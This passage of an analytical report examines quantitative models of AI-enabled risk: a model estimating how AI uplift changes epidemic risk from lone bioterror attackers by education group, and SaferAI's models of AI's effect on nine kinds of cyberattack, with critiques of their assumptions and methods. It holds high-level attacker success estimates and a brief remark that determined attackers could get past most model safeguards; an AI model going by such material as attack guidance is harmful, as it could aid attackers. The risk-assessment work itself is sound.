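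These barriers also do little to stop someone who only wants to cause damage. A person who wants to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't need to be paid and may not care about being caught. In the example, such a beginner's chance of success would rise from 1% to the full 90%. Axios also quotes the security executive Kevin Mandia as saying fear of American retaliation will probably deter hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure. The threat of retaliation gives a government good reason to hold back, but it is a much weaker deterrent for an individual who expects to remain anonymous.

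## Whether many weak attackers outweigh a few strong ones

A small gain for each beginner could add more risk than a large gain for each expert, because there are far more beginners. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk of AI-enabled bioterrorism depends on who the tools help most. It contrasts the average American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise or resources, with someone who has a laboratory and a doctorate in biochemistry.

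Righetti's model of lone attackers who want to start an epidemic divides people into three groups: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology (biologists), those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (graduates), and everyone else. For each group, it estimates how many people there are, how many would try and how often they would succeed.

### Six inputs

The model multiplies six numbers to estimate the deaths expected in a year:

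- People with the means: those in each group who could afford the equipment.
- Laboratory success: the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them.
- Operational success: the share of those people who could also do it in the real world, where they have to set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus.
- Intent: the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic.
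- Spread: the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- Deaths: the average number of people such an epidemic would kill.

The arrows in the next table show how Righetti changes the inputs for a hypothetical AI system that just meets the example biology threshold, with its ten-point gain for graduates in the laboratory. The figures assume that nobody adds new safeguards.

| Input | Biologists | Graduates | Everyone else |
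|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Spread | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti ran these inputs through a Monte Carlo simulation. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). That is a change from one epidemic in about 670 years to one in about 95 (author's arithmetic). The risk grows sevenfold, less than the elevenfold growth in the number of capable people, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

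### The risk from each group

Righetti does not break the final risk down by group, so the results below are this report's own approximation, calculated by multiplying the values in the table. Their totals differ slightly from the simulation's because the simulation draws from ranges of values.

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | With AI | Share of risk without AI | Share with AI |
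|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.12% | 0.24% | 74% | 21% |
| Graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 19% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% | 6% | 18% |
| All | 0.16% | 1.14% | 100% | 100% |

Biologists account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. AI doubles the risk from biologists but makes the risk from graduates 22 times as large. It raises the share of biologists capable of the laboratory work by 20 percentage points and the share of graduates by only 10, but that adds 30,000 capable biologists and two million capable graduates.

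On these figures, a developer that gave verified biologists full access to the system and denied it to everyone else would prevent about seven eighths of the added risk (author's arithmetic). A safeguard aimed only at biologists would prevent about one eighth.

Righetti's tables give inconsistent figures for operational success. The summary gives 33% for graduates and everyone else, but later tables give 26%. Several tables also label the row as the share of people who "would still be caught", which is the opposite of success. The figures must be success rates, because another table lists nearly identical numbers under that name and Righetti explains why biologists should do better. If they were failure rates, the risk with AI would be about 2.7% a year, far above the published result.

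The choice between 26% and 33% hardly affects the comparison. At 33%, the biologists' share of the risk falls from 70% to 18%. Righetti also mentions raising the rate to 50%, because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable. At 50%, the biologists' share falls from 60% to 12% (author's arithmetic).

Righetti keeps operational success the same in the AI scenario, assuming that the system's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the newly capable people.

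### Money and persistence

The graduates in this model are weak attackers in skill but not in money, because Righetti counts only people who could spend between $10,000 and $100,000 on equipment. About 75% of American adults could afford the lower amount and about 50% the higher one, judging from data on wealth and income. After adjustments for education and age, the model keeps about 60% of American biologists and graduates, and 30% of everyone else.

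The model then scales the American numbers to the whole world by a factor of 3.5 to 4. The world has about 25 times as many people as the United States, but a much smaller share of them have both a relevant degree and this much money. One reviewer asked whether attackers need their own money, since they could take out a loan.

Choosing the lower equipment cost instead of the higher one would increase the number of Americans in the model by only about half (author's arithmetic). But if AI made the work much cheaper, it could bring in many people outside rich countries, an effect Righetti mentions but does not model.

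Time excludes more people than money does. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who spend at least one month, 32% continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years, so about half give up each time the duration doubles.

These figures draw on a survey, 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons, and 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. Records of known plots probably overstate persistence, because people who quit after a few weeks leave little trace. But many of the plots ended in arrest, and some of those attackers would have continued longer.

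Persistence matters because graduates need a long time to succeed without AI. The median respondent in the survey gave them a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that 63% of graduates' successes would come from people who spend at least a year trying, and 85% from those who spend at least six months. The typical graduate who succeeds is therefore much more determined than the typical graduate who tries.

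AI could change this by speeding up the work. In an example from Righetti, ten people are willing to spend one month on an attack, but only two of them would continue for three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts for a 50% chance. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, and the time each person is willing to spend stays the same, the average rises to five.

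Righetti's AI scenario may overstate the effect on impatient attackers. The ten-point gain comes from a hypothetical trial in which graduates have three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory. The model applies the same gain to every graduate who would spend at least one month, including the 68% who would quit before three months.

If people who quit early gained nothing, the average gain would be 3.2 points instead of ten. Graduates' yearly risk with AI would then be about 0.26%, almost the same as the biologists' 0.24% (author's arithmetic). The true figure could be higher, because AI might encourage people to continue or help the most persistent by more than ten points.

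### Estimates of success without AI

Published estimates of what people can do without AI vary widely. Righetti drew on three main sources for laboratory success.

| Source | Biologists or other skilled people | Graduates or other novices |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts in the 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | About 11% | About 1% |
| Calculation from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery | About 13% | About 0.02% |
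| Righetti's choice, with 90% interval | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

Other expert bodies have described the difficulty without giving a probability. Among the assessments Righetti cites, a World Health Organization working group concluded in 2015 that a skilled technician, or undergraduates who work with viruses, could recreate a dangerous virus with sustained effort. The US National Academies judged in 2018 that one person with fairly common laboratory skills could make most viruses of one broad class. But a 2023 paper by Montague found that lone attackers and very small organisations lack the resources.

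The experts Righetti interviewed were just as divided. Some thought even a biologist would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

This disagreement greatly affects the estimate of today's risk. If biologists succeed 65% of the time, the middle of Rose and colleagues' range, the yearly risk they pose without AI is 0.39% instead of 0.12%. AI could then raise that risk to at most 0.60%, because their success rate can't exceed 100% (author's arithmetic).

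The assumed starting rate has much less effect on the graduates' risk with AI. The scenario adds ten percentage points whether they start at 0.02% or 5%, so they end up between 10% and 15%. Most of their added risk therefore comes from the assumed ten points, and no trial has yet found a gain that large in the laboratory. In the 2025 trial with 153 beginners, AI had no clear effect on how many finished.

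### Guessed intent

The model also depends on how many people would try, and the evidence on this is especially weak. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and an epidemic could kill the people they claim to fight for. But some doomsday cults and extremists want mass death, and a lone attacker may have fewer allies to protect.

Righetti compared several ways to estimate intent:

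| Method | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts with unconventional weapons, for graduates | About 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents, as a comparison | About 0.1 |
| People who hold extreme beliefs and act on them violently | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for graduates | At most 0.01 to 100 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. Righetti chose 0.03 for graduates, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. On a logarithmic scale, 0.03 is about halfway between the figures in the first two rows.

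In an appendix to the same report, Righetti concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously attempt such an attack in a given year. That is 0.001 per million, one thirtieth of the main model's figure for graduates. For 20 million graduates, the appendix figure means one attempt about every 50 years, while the main figure means one about every 20 months (author's arithmetic).

If the lower rate applied to graduates and the rate for everyone else fell in proportion, biologists would still account for about 89% of the risk with AI. If the rates for all three groups fell in the same proportion, their shares would stay the same, but the total risk with AI would be about 0.04% a year instead of 1.1% (author's arithmetic).

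The historical record offers a rough check on the main model's figures, which imply about 80 serious attempts worldwide over 30 years, three quarters of them by people without a relevant degree (author's arithmetic). START's database has 13 cases since the early 1990s in which individuals sought a biological weapon other than a toxin, and not all of those individuals would have wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts leave no public record, which is possible, or the model's intent figures are too high.

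A constant yearly rate may also be unrealistic. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so interest in causing an epidemic could surge after a widely reported attack or discovery. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

To work out which group matters more, an assessor needs to know how much more likely a biologist is than a graduate to attempt an attack. The next table varies only this ratio and assumes AI does not change anyone's intent (author's arithmetic).

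| Biologist's intent compared with a graduate's | Biologists' risk as a multiple of graduates', without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 10 times as high | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 times as high | 39 | 7 |

Righetti assumes that without AI, biologists are 10 times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they know more about what is possible and would expect a better chance of success. Under that assumption, AI shifts most of the risk from biologists to graduates. If the two groups are equally likely to try, graduates already pose the greater risk today. If biologists are 100 times as likely to try, they remain the greater risk even with AI. With AI, the two groups pose equal risks when biologists are about 14 times as likely to try, which is not far above the assumed 10.

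The survey's central estimates are that about one biologist in 100,000 and one non-expert in ten million would try each year, which makes a biologist 100 times as likely to try. Righetti gave these answers little weight because some seemed absurdly high. Four of the model's 11 reviewers argued the opposite, that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two disagreed with them.

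The scenario also assumes that AI doubles the intent of graduates and everyone else, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. This is plausible, but Righetti gives no data for the size of the increase. He also leaves biologists' intent unchanged, although AI doubles their chance of success in the laboratory too. One reviewer considered raising the intent figures but decided that would be too speculative. Without the doubling, the total risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, and graduates would account for half of it (author's arithmetic).

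### Sensitivity runs

Righetti tested how expected deaths change when graduates become more capable, more willing or both. The last column uses the same point values as before (author's arithmetic).

| Change, for graduates only | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 2,000 | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success rises to 10% | Under 10,000 | 0.44% |
| Intent rises to one per million | Under 33,000 | 1.2% |
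| Both | Over 100,000 | 10.5% |

The combined effect is large because the model multiplies its inputs. Laboratory success rises tenfold and intent about 33-fold, so graduates' risk rises about 330-fold. Righetti concludes that an assessor who ignores this interaction could greatly underestimate the risk.

The runs changed intent by more than laboratory success, so they do not show that intent matters more. Doubling either input doubles the graduates' risk, but intent is more uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for graduates' intent covers a factor of 100, compared with 40 for laboratory success, 7 for operational success, and 4 each for spread and the number of graduates. If these inputs are independent and their errors are roughly proportional, intent accounts for about half of the uncertainty in the graduates' yearly risk and laboratory success for about a third (author's arithmetic).

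An uplift trial can therefore reduce only part of the uncertainty. Even if it measured the graduates' laboratory success exactly, with and without AI, the other inputs could still change the risk estimate more than 100-fold. Righetti expects intent to be the hardest input to estimate, but thinks government agencies with secret information may be able to narrow the range.

### Reviews by experts and forecasters

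In March and April 2025, six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting events) reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Righetti chose experts with different published views and asked everyone to spend about five hours on the task.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, which included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey figures for persistence, success and intent come from it. The next table compares the results, using medians for each group.

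| Source | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without → with AI | Expected deaths a year, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Williams and colleagues | 0.3% → about 2% | Not compared |

Righetti describes the reviewers' estimates as similar, and they are close compared with the width of the intervals. The estimated increases from AI differ much more. AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's estimate, 6,000 in the reviewers' and 2,000 in the experts' (author's arithmetic). These increases are approximate because they are calculated from separate medians, but they matter more for marginal risk than the total number of expected deaths.

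The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own, and the draft may have influenced them. Even so, some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same input did not overlap, and similar medians can hide this sort of disagreement.

Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues had not seen Righetti's estimates, so their answers are a better test. But the survey was not fully independent, since Righetti helped run it and used its answers to set some of the model's inputs. The survey's questions also did not match the model exactly. Righetti suggests that the survey's figure for today's risk is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents.

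### The $100 billion line

Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires either thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The 12,000 additional deaths a year would amount to an annual loss of about $100 billion if each life is valued at $8.75 million, a figure based on US government guidance. Righetti concludes that an AI system with these abilities would reach the level of severe harm and would probably need targeted safeguards.

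Whether the estimate reaches $100 billion depends on several choices:

- At $3 million per life, a value Righetti considers defensible for the whole world, the added deaths are worth $36 billion.
- With the 11 reviewers' median estimates and the US value, they are worth about $53 billion.
- Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the midpoints of the simulated results. The averages are higher because a few simulations produce enormous losses. If the results follow a lognormal curve, which is the shape of most of the inputs, the averages are about four times as high and the added deaths are worth more than $400 billion.

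The calculations in this list are the author's.

The comparison also mixes an outcome with an average. OpenAI defines severe harm by its outcome, and any epidemic in the model would qualify because it kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti's 12,000 deaths are an average over many years, in nearly all of which nobody dies. So the model is more useful for estimating the chance of severe harm than for deciding whether an epidemic is severe. OpenAI would still have to decide whether an extra 1% chance of such an epidemic each year is acceptable.

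### Deadlier attacks and larger groups

The calculation by group assumes that every successful attack is equally dangerous, whoever carries it out. Both sets of reviewers thought the chance of spread would differ between groups, and one expected biologists to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as graduates. A much smaller gap would change the answer. Even with AI, biologists would account for half of all expected deaths if their epidemics killed about 3.7 times as many people as everyone else's (author's arithmetic).

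AI could also make attacks deadlier, so in a second scenario Righetti assumes that the system can identify more dangerous viruses as well. The number of capable people stays the same and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. The scenario makes epidemics deadlier by the same amount for all three groups. If only biologists could use this help, they would account for much more of the risk.

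The model covers only individuals and groups of up to five, so it leaves out the strongest attackers. AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by graduates by about 0.66 percentage points. If one larger group tried to start an epidemic every ten years, AI would add the same yearly risk by raising that group's chance of success by 6.6 points (author's arithmetic). That is less than the ten points Righetti assumes for graduates in the laboratory, although the group would also have to release the virus and start an epidemic. A sect like Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but lacked practical skill, might gain 6.6 points, so a few strong attackers could matter as much as 20 million weak ones.

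## Which assumptions drive estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so people who model cyber risk have far more cases to learn from than people who model biological attacks. They still have to guess many inputs, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often conceal attacks. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published SaferAI's estimates of how AI changes the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They found no consistent relation between an attacker's level and the effect of AI. But the attackers in the nine cases also differ in what they attack and how, so this result is limited evidence about the role of attackers' resources.

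### Nine attackers, targets and methods

Each of the nine models combines an attacker level on RAND's scale with a target and a method. The last column compares the yearly damage expected if attackers use the best AI of late 2025 with the damage expected if they have no useful AI.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Redirecting invoice payments | Rises most |
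| Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Rises |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Rises |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Stealing and encrypting data for ransom | Rises |
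| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Stealing and encrypting data for ransom | Falls |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Causing power cuts | Rises |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | A multi-state electricity company | Causing power cuts | Rises |
| Espionage | OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace manufacturer | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Falls |

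AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing, where AI can already write personalised emails and research their recipients. Above that level, the effect did not clearly grow or shrink with the attacker's capability.

The models also estimate damage for a hypothetical "saturated" AI, which can reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they use, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Expected damage was higher with this AI than with the AI of late 2025.

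### How one estimate works

The model of ransomware attacks on small firms is the only one for which Murray and colleagues published the full baseline. It multiplies four numbers:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts per group a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million damage per success = about $102 million a year

The figure of ten groups is itself the product of several estimates. It starts with about 700 criminals and gangs that use ransomware supplied by larger gangs, of which an assumed 200 are groups at OC3. Of those 200, 40% attack firms of this size. Of the groups that do, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw.

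The number of attempts each group makes per year was even harder to estimate. A calculation based on working time gave 150, one based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs to get paid to stay motivated gave 400. The model uses 200. The figure of 350 assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds, but the model's own success rate is 6.4%, which would raise the figure to about 550 (author's arithmetic). An error in one input can therefore carry over into another.

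The success rate depends on nine stages, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success. To estimate how AI would change the inputs, experts imagined attackers with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For the AI of late 2025, simulated experts raised their most likely estimate of the chance of getting malicious code to run from 50% to 61%, and raised no other stage by more than about six percentage points. These small improvements can still compound into a substantial one, since multiplying the most likely values for all nine stages gives an overall success rate of about 11%, an uplift ratio of 1.7 (author's arithmetic).

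The link between benchmark scores and damage is sometimes weak. The model ties the size of ransom payments to Cybench because Cybench better indicates how effectively attackers could encrypt data, which can affect ransom negotiations. But Murray and colleagues doubt that payments depend much on either benchmark. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later SaferAI post, reports that estimated risk changed much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. The post suggests that BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so experts can learn more from them about what an AI could do in an actual attack.

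With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates give a final range for yearly damage of $9 million to $1.7 billion, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The top of this range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving from that AI to saturated AI only nearly doubles the most likely figure, from $103 million to $196 million.

### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 human cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms. They answered separately, discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then answered again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario.

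Murray and colleagues also simulated experts for all nine scenarios by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five characters, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Eight of the nine estimates of AI's effect are therefore based on a language model's judgement.

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage per attack were each 70% lower, their total damage would be about 1/37 of the human estimate (author's arithmetic). In the full results, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times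 the simulated one.

The two groups' estimates for late 2025 assumed somewhat different AI capabilities. On Cybench, the humans assumed AI that could solve a task the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes, while the simulated experts assumed AI that could solve one that had taken 43 minutes. But for saturated AI, both groups assumed the same tasks, and the humans still predicted much larger increases.

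The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. Some thought AI would bring in new attackers. Others replied that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware scheme is not technical, citing the one-bitcoin deposit that the gang LockBit had required. Some expected AI to increase the number of attempts by automating the slowest technical work, while others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attracting attention.

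These experts did not reliably know when they were uncertain. If they had, those furthest from the group's average should have given the widest ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently did not notice that their figure with AI was only a third of the baseline. However, an expert far from the average is not necessarily wrong, because the whole group could be mistaken.

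The experts also disagreed about attackers' resources. Some argued that AI would raise the average success rate of OC3 groups by helping the weaker ones, even if it did nothing for the stronger ones. Others thought that any established OC3 group must already have the necessary skills. The experts noted that weaker groups may make fewer attacks and so count for less in the total.

Suppose two of ten attacker groups are strong, make 80% of all attempts, and succeed 10% of the time with or without AI. Suppose also that AI raises the other eight groups' success rate from 2% to 6%.

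| How the average counts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group equally | 3.6% | 6.8% | 1.9 |
| Each attempt equally | 8.4% | 9.2% | 1.1 |

An estimate of total damage requires the average over attempts. An expert who pictures a typical group will give something closer to the average over groups, which could greatly overstate AI's effect on the total (author's arithmetic).

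### Why risk seemed to fall for two attackers

The apparent falls in risk for espionage and large-firm ransomware could suggest that AI makes some capable attackers less effective. The simulated experts reasoned that 2025 AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, although they acknowledged that an OC5 operation could probably limit such problems. Small reductions in several inputs then multiplied into a larger fall in total risk.

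But Murray and colleagues trace the result partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that pulled up the average. The simulated experts tended to replace these ranges with narrower, more even ones, which lowered the average even where the best guess stayed the same.

For quantities, the models calculate the average from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

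average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline low, best-guess and high values for the number of attackers are 1, 10 and 40, which gives a weighted average of 13.5. If a simulated expert predicts that AI makes no difference but gives 7, 10 and 13, the average falls to 10. If the averages for attempts and damage per success fall by the same proportion, expected damage falls by about 59%, even though the best guesses are unchanged (author's arithmetic).

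The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders strong attackers. The same flaw could have reduced the estimated increases in other scenarios, and Murray and colleagues found that it lowered individual inputs in the data breach, access broker and denial-of-service models. They could have avoided it by asking for the change from the baseline instead of a new range, so that an answer of "no effect" would leave the average unchanged.

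### Which inputs account for the increase

To find out where the added risk came from, Murray and colleagues used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The modeller starts with every input at its baseline value, then switches the inputs one at a time to their values with AI and records how much each switch raises the total risk. An input's effect can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

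In these models the calculation is much simpler, because total risk is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each input then adds the same amount in any order, namely the logarithm of its own gain. An input's share of the change is:

share = ln(gain of this input) / sum of the absolute values of ln(gain) for all inputs

If AI doubles the number of attackers, makes success 1.5 times as likely and makes each success 1.2 times as damaging, total risk rises to 3.6 times its original level. The logarithms of these factors are 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18, so the number of attackers accounts for 54% of the increase, the chance of success for 32% and the damage per success for 14% (author's arithmetic). If AI lowers an input, that input's share is negative.

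No single input dominated across the nine scenarios. An input that was crucial in one scenario could make little difference, or even reduce risk, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to limited infrastructure and the greater risk of arrest.

Within a single scenario, the attack stage that contributes most to the rise in the chance of success can change as AI improves. In the human experts' estimates for small firms, gaining administrator rights accounted for most of the rise with late-2025 AI. With saturated AI, the rise was spread more evenly across several stages, including moving from one machine to another. A defender who planned only for late-2025 AI could therefore protect the wrong stage.

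These shares don't show how much AI raises total risk. Gains of 1.07, 1.04 and 1.02 would give almost the same percentages as the example above, but total risk would rise by only 14% (author's arithmetic). An input that AI doesn't change has a share of zero, even if it strongly affects total damage.

### Which inputs account for the uncertainty

*Borgonovo's delta* measures how much learning the true value of one input would change the modeller's view of the result. The modeller compares the spread of results when everything varies with the spread when one input is fixed, then averages the difference over that input's possible values. In symbols, with f(y) as the distribution of total risk and f(y | x) as the distribution when the input equals x:

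delta = ½ × average over x of ∫ | f(y) − f(y | x) | dy

A delta of zero means fixing the input doesn't change the distribution, and a delta near one means it changes the distribution almost completely. Suppose damage is equally likely to be above or below $100 million. If learning the number of attackers always shifted those chances to 90% and 10%, in either direction, its delta would be 0.4. If learning the damage per success shifted them only to 60% and 40%, its delta would be 0.1 (author's arithmetic).

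Murray and colleagues found that all four inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty. This is partly because each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so a run with a high number of attackers is more likely to use an expert who also guesses high on everything else. The similar contributions could therefore reflect disagreement between experts as much as uncertainty about each input.

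In the published ranges for small-firm ransomware, uncertainty is spread less evenly across the inputs. The baseline number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, while attempts per group range only from 75 to 500. If the inputs are independent and their errors are roughly proportional, the number of groups accounts for about half of the uncertainty in baseline damage, the chance of success for about a quarter, attempts per group for a seventh, and damage per success for less than a tenth (author's arithmetic). On these assumptions, the number of groups willing and able to attack is the most uncertain input, much as intent was in Righetti's biological model.

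Uncertainty about the number of groups would matter to a regulator with a limit on yearly damage, but not to one with a limit on the uplift ratio. If the true number were 40 instead of ten and AI multiplied it by the same amount, baseline damage and marginal risk would both be four times as high, but the ratio would not change.

### What the results reveal about attackers' resources

Every model keeps the attacker's level fixed, so neither Shapley values nor Borgonovo's delta measures the effect of the attacker's resources. These methods compare the influence of inputs such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts, but they cannot show what would happen if an OC3 group had OC1 resources. The only evidence on that question comes from comparing whole scenarios, which differ in several ways at once.

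Such a comparison can hide a large effect. Suppose that AI helps amateurs twice as much as it helps syndicates when both use the same method against the same target, and that it helps twice as much with ransomware as with phishing.

| | Phishing | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio for amateurs | 3 | 6 |
| Uplift ratio for syndicates | 1.5 | 3 |

The attacker's level halves or doubles the effect of AI in each column. A modeller who compared only amateurs' phishing with syndicates' ransomware would not see this, because the ratio is 3 for both.

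Murray and colleagues also limited the comparison by including only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a non-negligible difference. This was reasonable for finding important risks, but it left out many cases where an attacker is too weak to benefit from AI or too strong to need it, which makes any relation between resources and uplift harder to see.

The models also leave out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. If AI made such an attack possible, the baseline without AI would be close to zero, so the uplift ratio would be enormous or undefined. The models can't yet handle this well, which Murray and colleagues call a fundamental challenge. Supporters of the ordinary profile worry most about newly capable attackers, so the exclusion removes some of the cases most important to their argument.

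Two pairs of scenarios come closer to a controlled comparison, but they change the target instead of the attacker. In the ransomware pair, the simulated experts estimated that AI would increase the number of OC3 groups attacking small firms but barely change the number attacking large ones. In the infrastructure pair, their estimates of the number of OC4 attackers grew more for the large electricity company, while their estimates of the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one. The estimates therefore don't consistently show that AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims.

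All nine models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. But access may depend on resources, because a state could run its own model while an amateur may have to get round a company's safeguards. Suppose AI triples an amateur's chance of success, but only one amateur in five can get an unguarded model. The average uplift ratio for amateurs is then 1.4, slightly less than for states if every state operation has access and AI makes its success 1.5 times as likely (author's arithmetic). Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of access to the model, but leave it out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards in 2025.

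### Newer AI and attackers who respond to profit

The risk models' estimate of what the best available AI could do was out of date within months. It relied on a Cybench score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score of 12.5% for an older OpenAI model. Murray and colleagues noted at the time that the BountyBench leaderboard lacked newer models, so they had probably underestimated what AI could do in October 2025.

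By December 2026, AI agents could break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. The saturated setting is probably a better guide to such systems than the setting for late 2025. But it is the highest level in the models, so they give the same estimates for an AI that can barely complete the hardest benchmark task and one that is far more capable. SaferAI says it is working on adding other evidence, including results from simulated networks and records of real incidents.

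In the comments on SaferAI's post, a reader called Fabien questioned whether experts should estimate so many separate inputs. He suggested describing the AI to them and asking directly for the total yearly damage. He argued that multiplying separate estimates misses feedback, since profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences.

Both effects can be large. If AI triples an attack's chance of success and higher profits double the number of attacks, damage rises sixfold. If defenders instead halve that tripled chance and the number of attacks stays the same, damage rises only 1.5 times (author's arithmetic). SaferAI agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show which inputs they disagree about. These are good reasons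 to keep the separate estimates, but they don't show that multiplying the estimates gives a reliable total. SaferAI hopes to check the result against direct estimates of the total.

Estimates of expected damage can also hide rare disasters. Murray and colleagues asked experts about average values, an approach they acknowledge makes extreme outcomes hard to judge. In their large infrastructure scenario, about a million customers lose power. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, describes a catastrophic attack on the US grid as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

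Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, report the chance of an extreme event separately from the average. They asked experts what would happen if AI that helps people build data-destroying worms became widely available. The median estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

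Data on real losses could eventually settle some of these disagreements. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that reviewers should re-examine a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses do not change. SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with incident data. Such a comparison would test the predicted total, but it would show the role of attackers' resources only if investigators could tell who carried out each attack and with what means.

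### A test that changes only the attacker

A cleaner test would keep the target, method and AI system the same and change only the attacker. For example, experts could consider a ransomware attack on a small firm with fixed defences, carried out by operations at OC1, OC2, OC3 and OC4. They would estimate each attacker's chance of success at every stage, with and without AI. The attackers should include some whom AI is unlikely to help and some who have almost no chance without it.

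The same experts should assess every attacker. An expert who tends to guess high would probably do so for all of them, so comparing each expert's own answers across attackers would remove much of the disagreement that makes SaferAI's totals so uncertain. They should estimate the number of attackers at each level separately, because a change in how many people attack is different from a change in what each can achieve.

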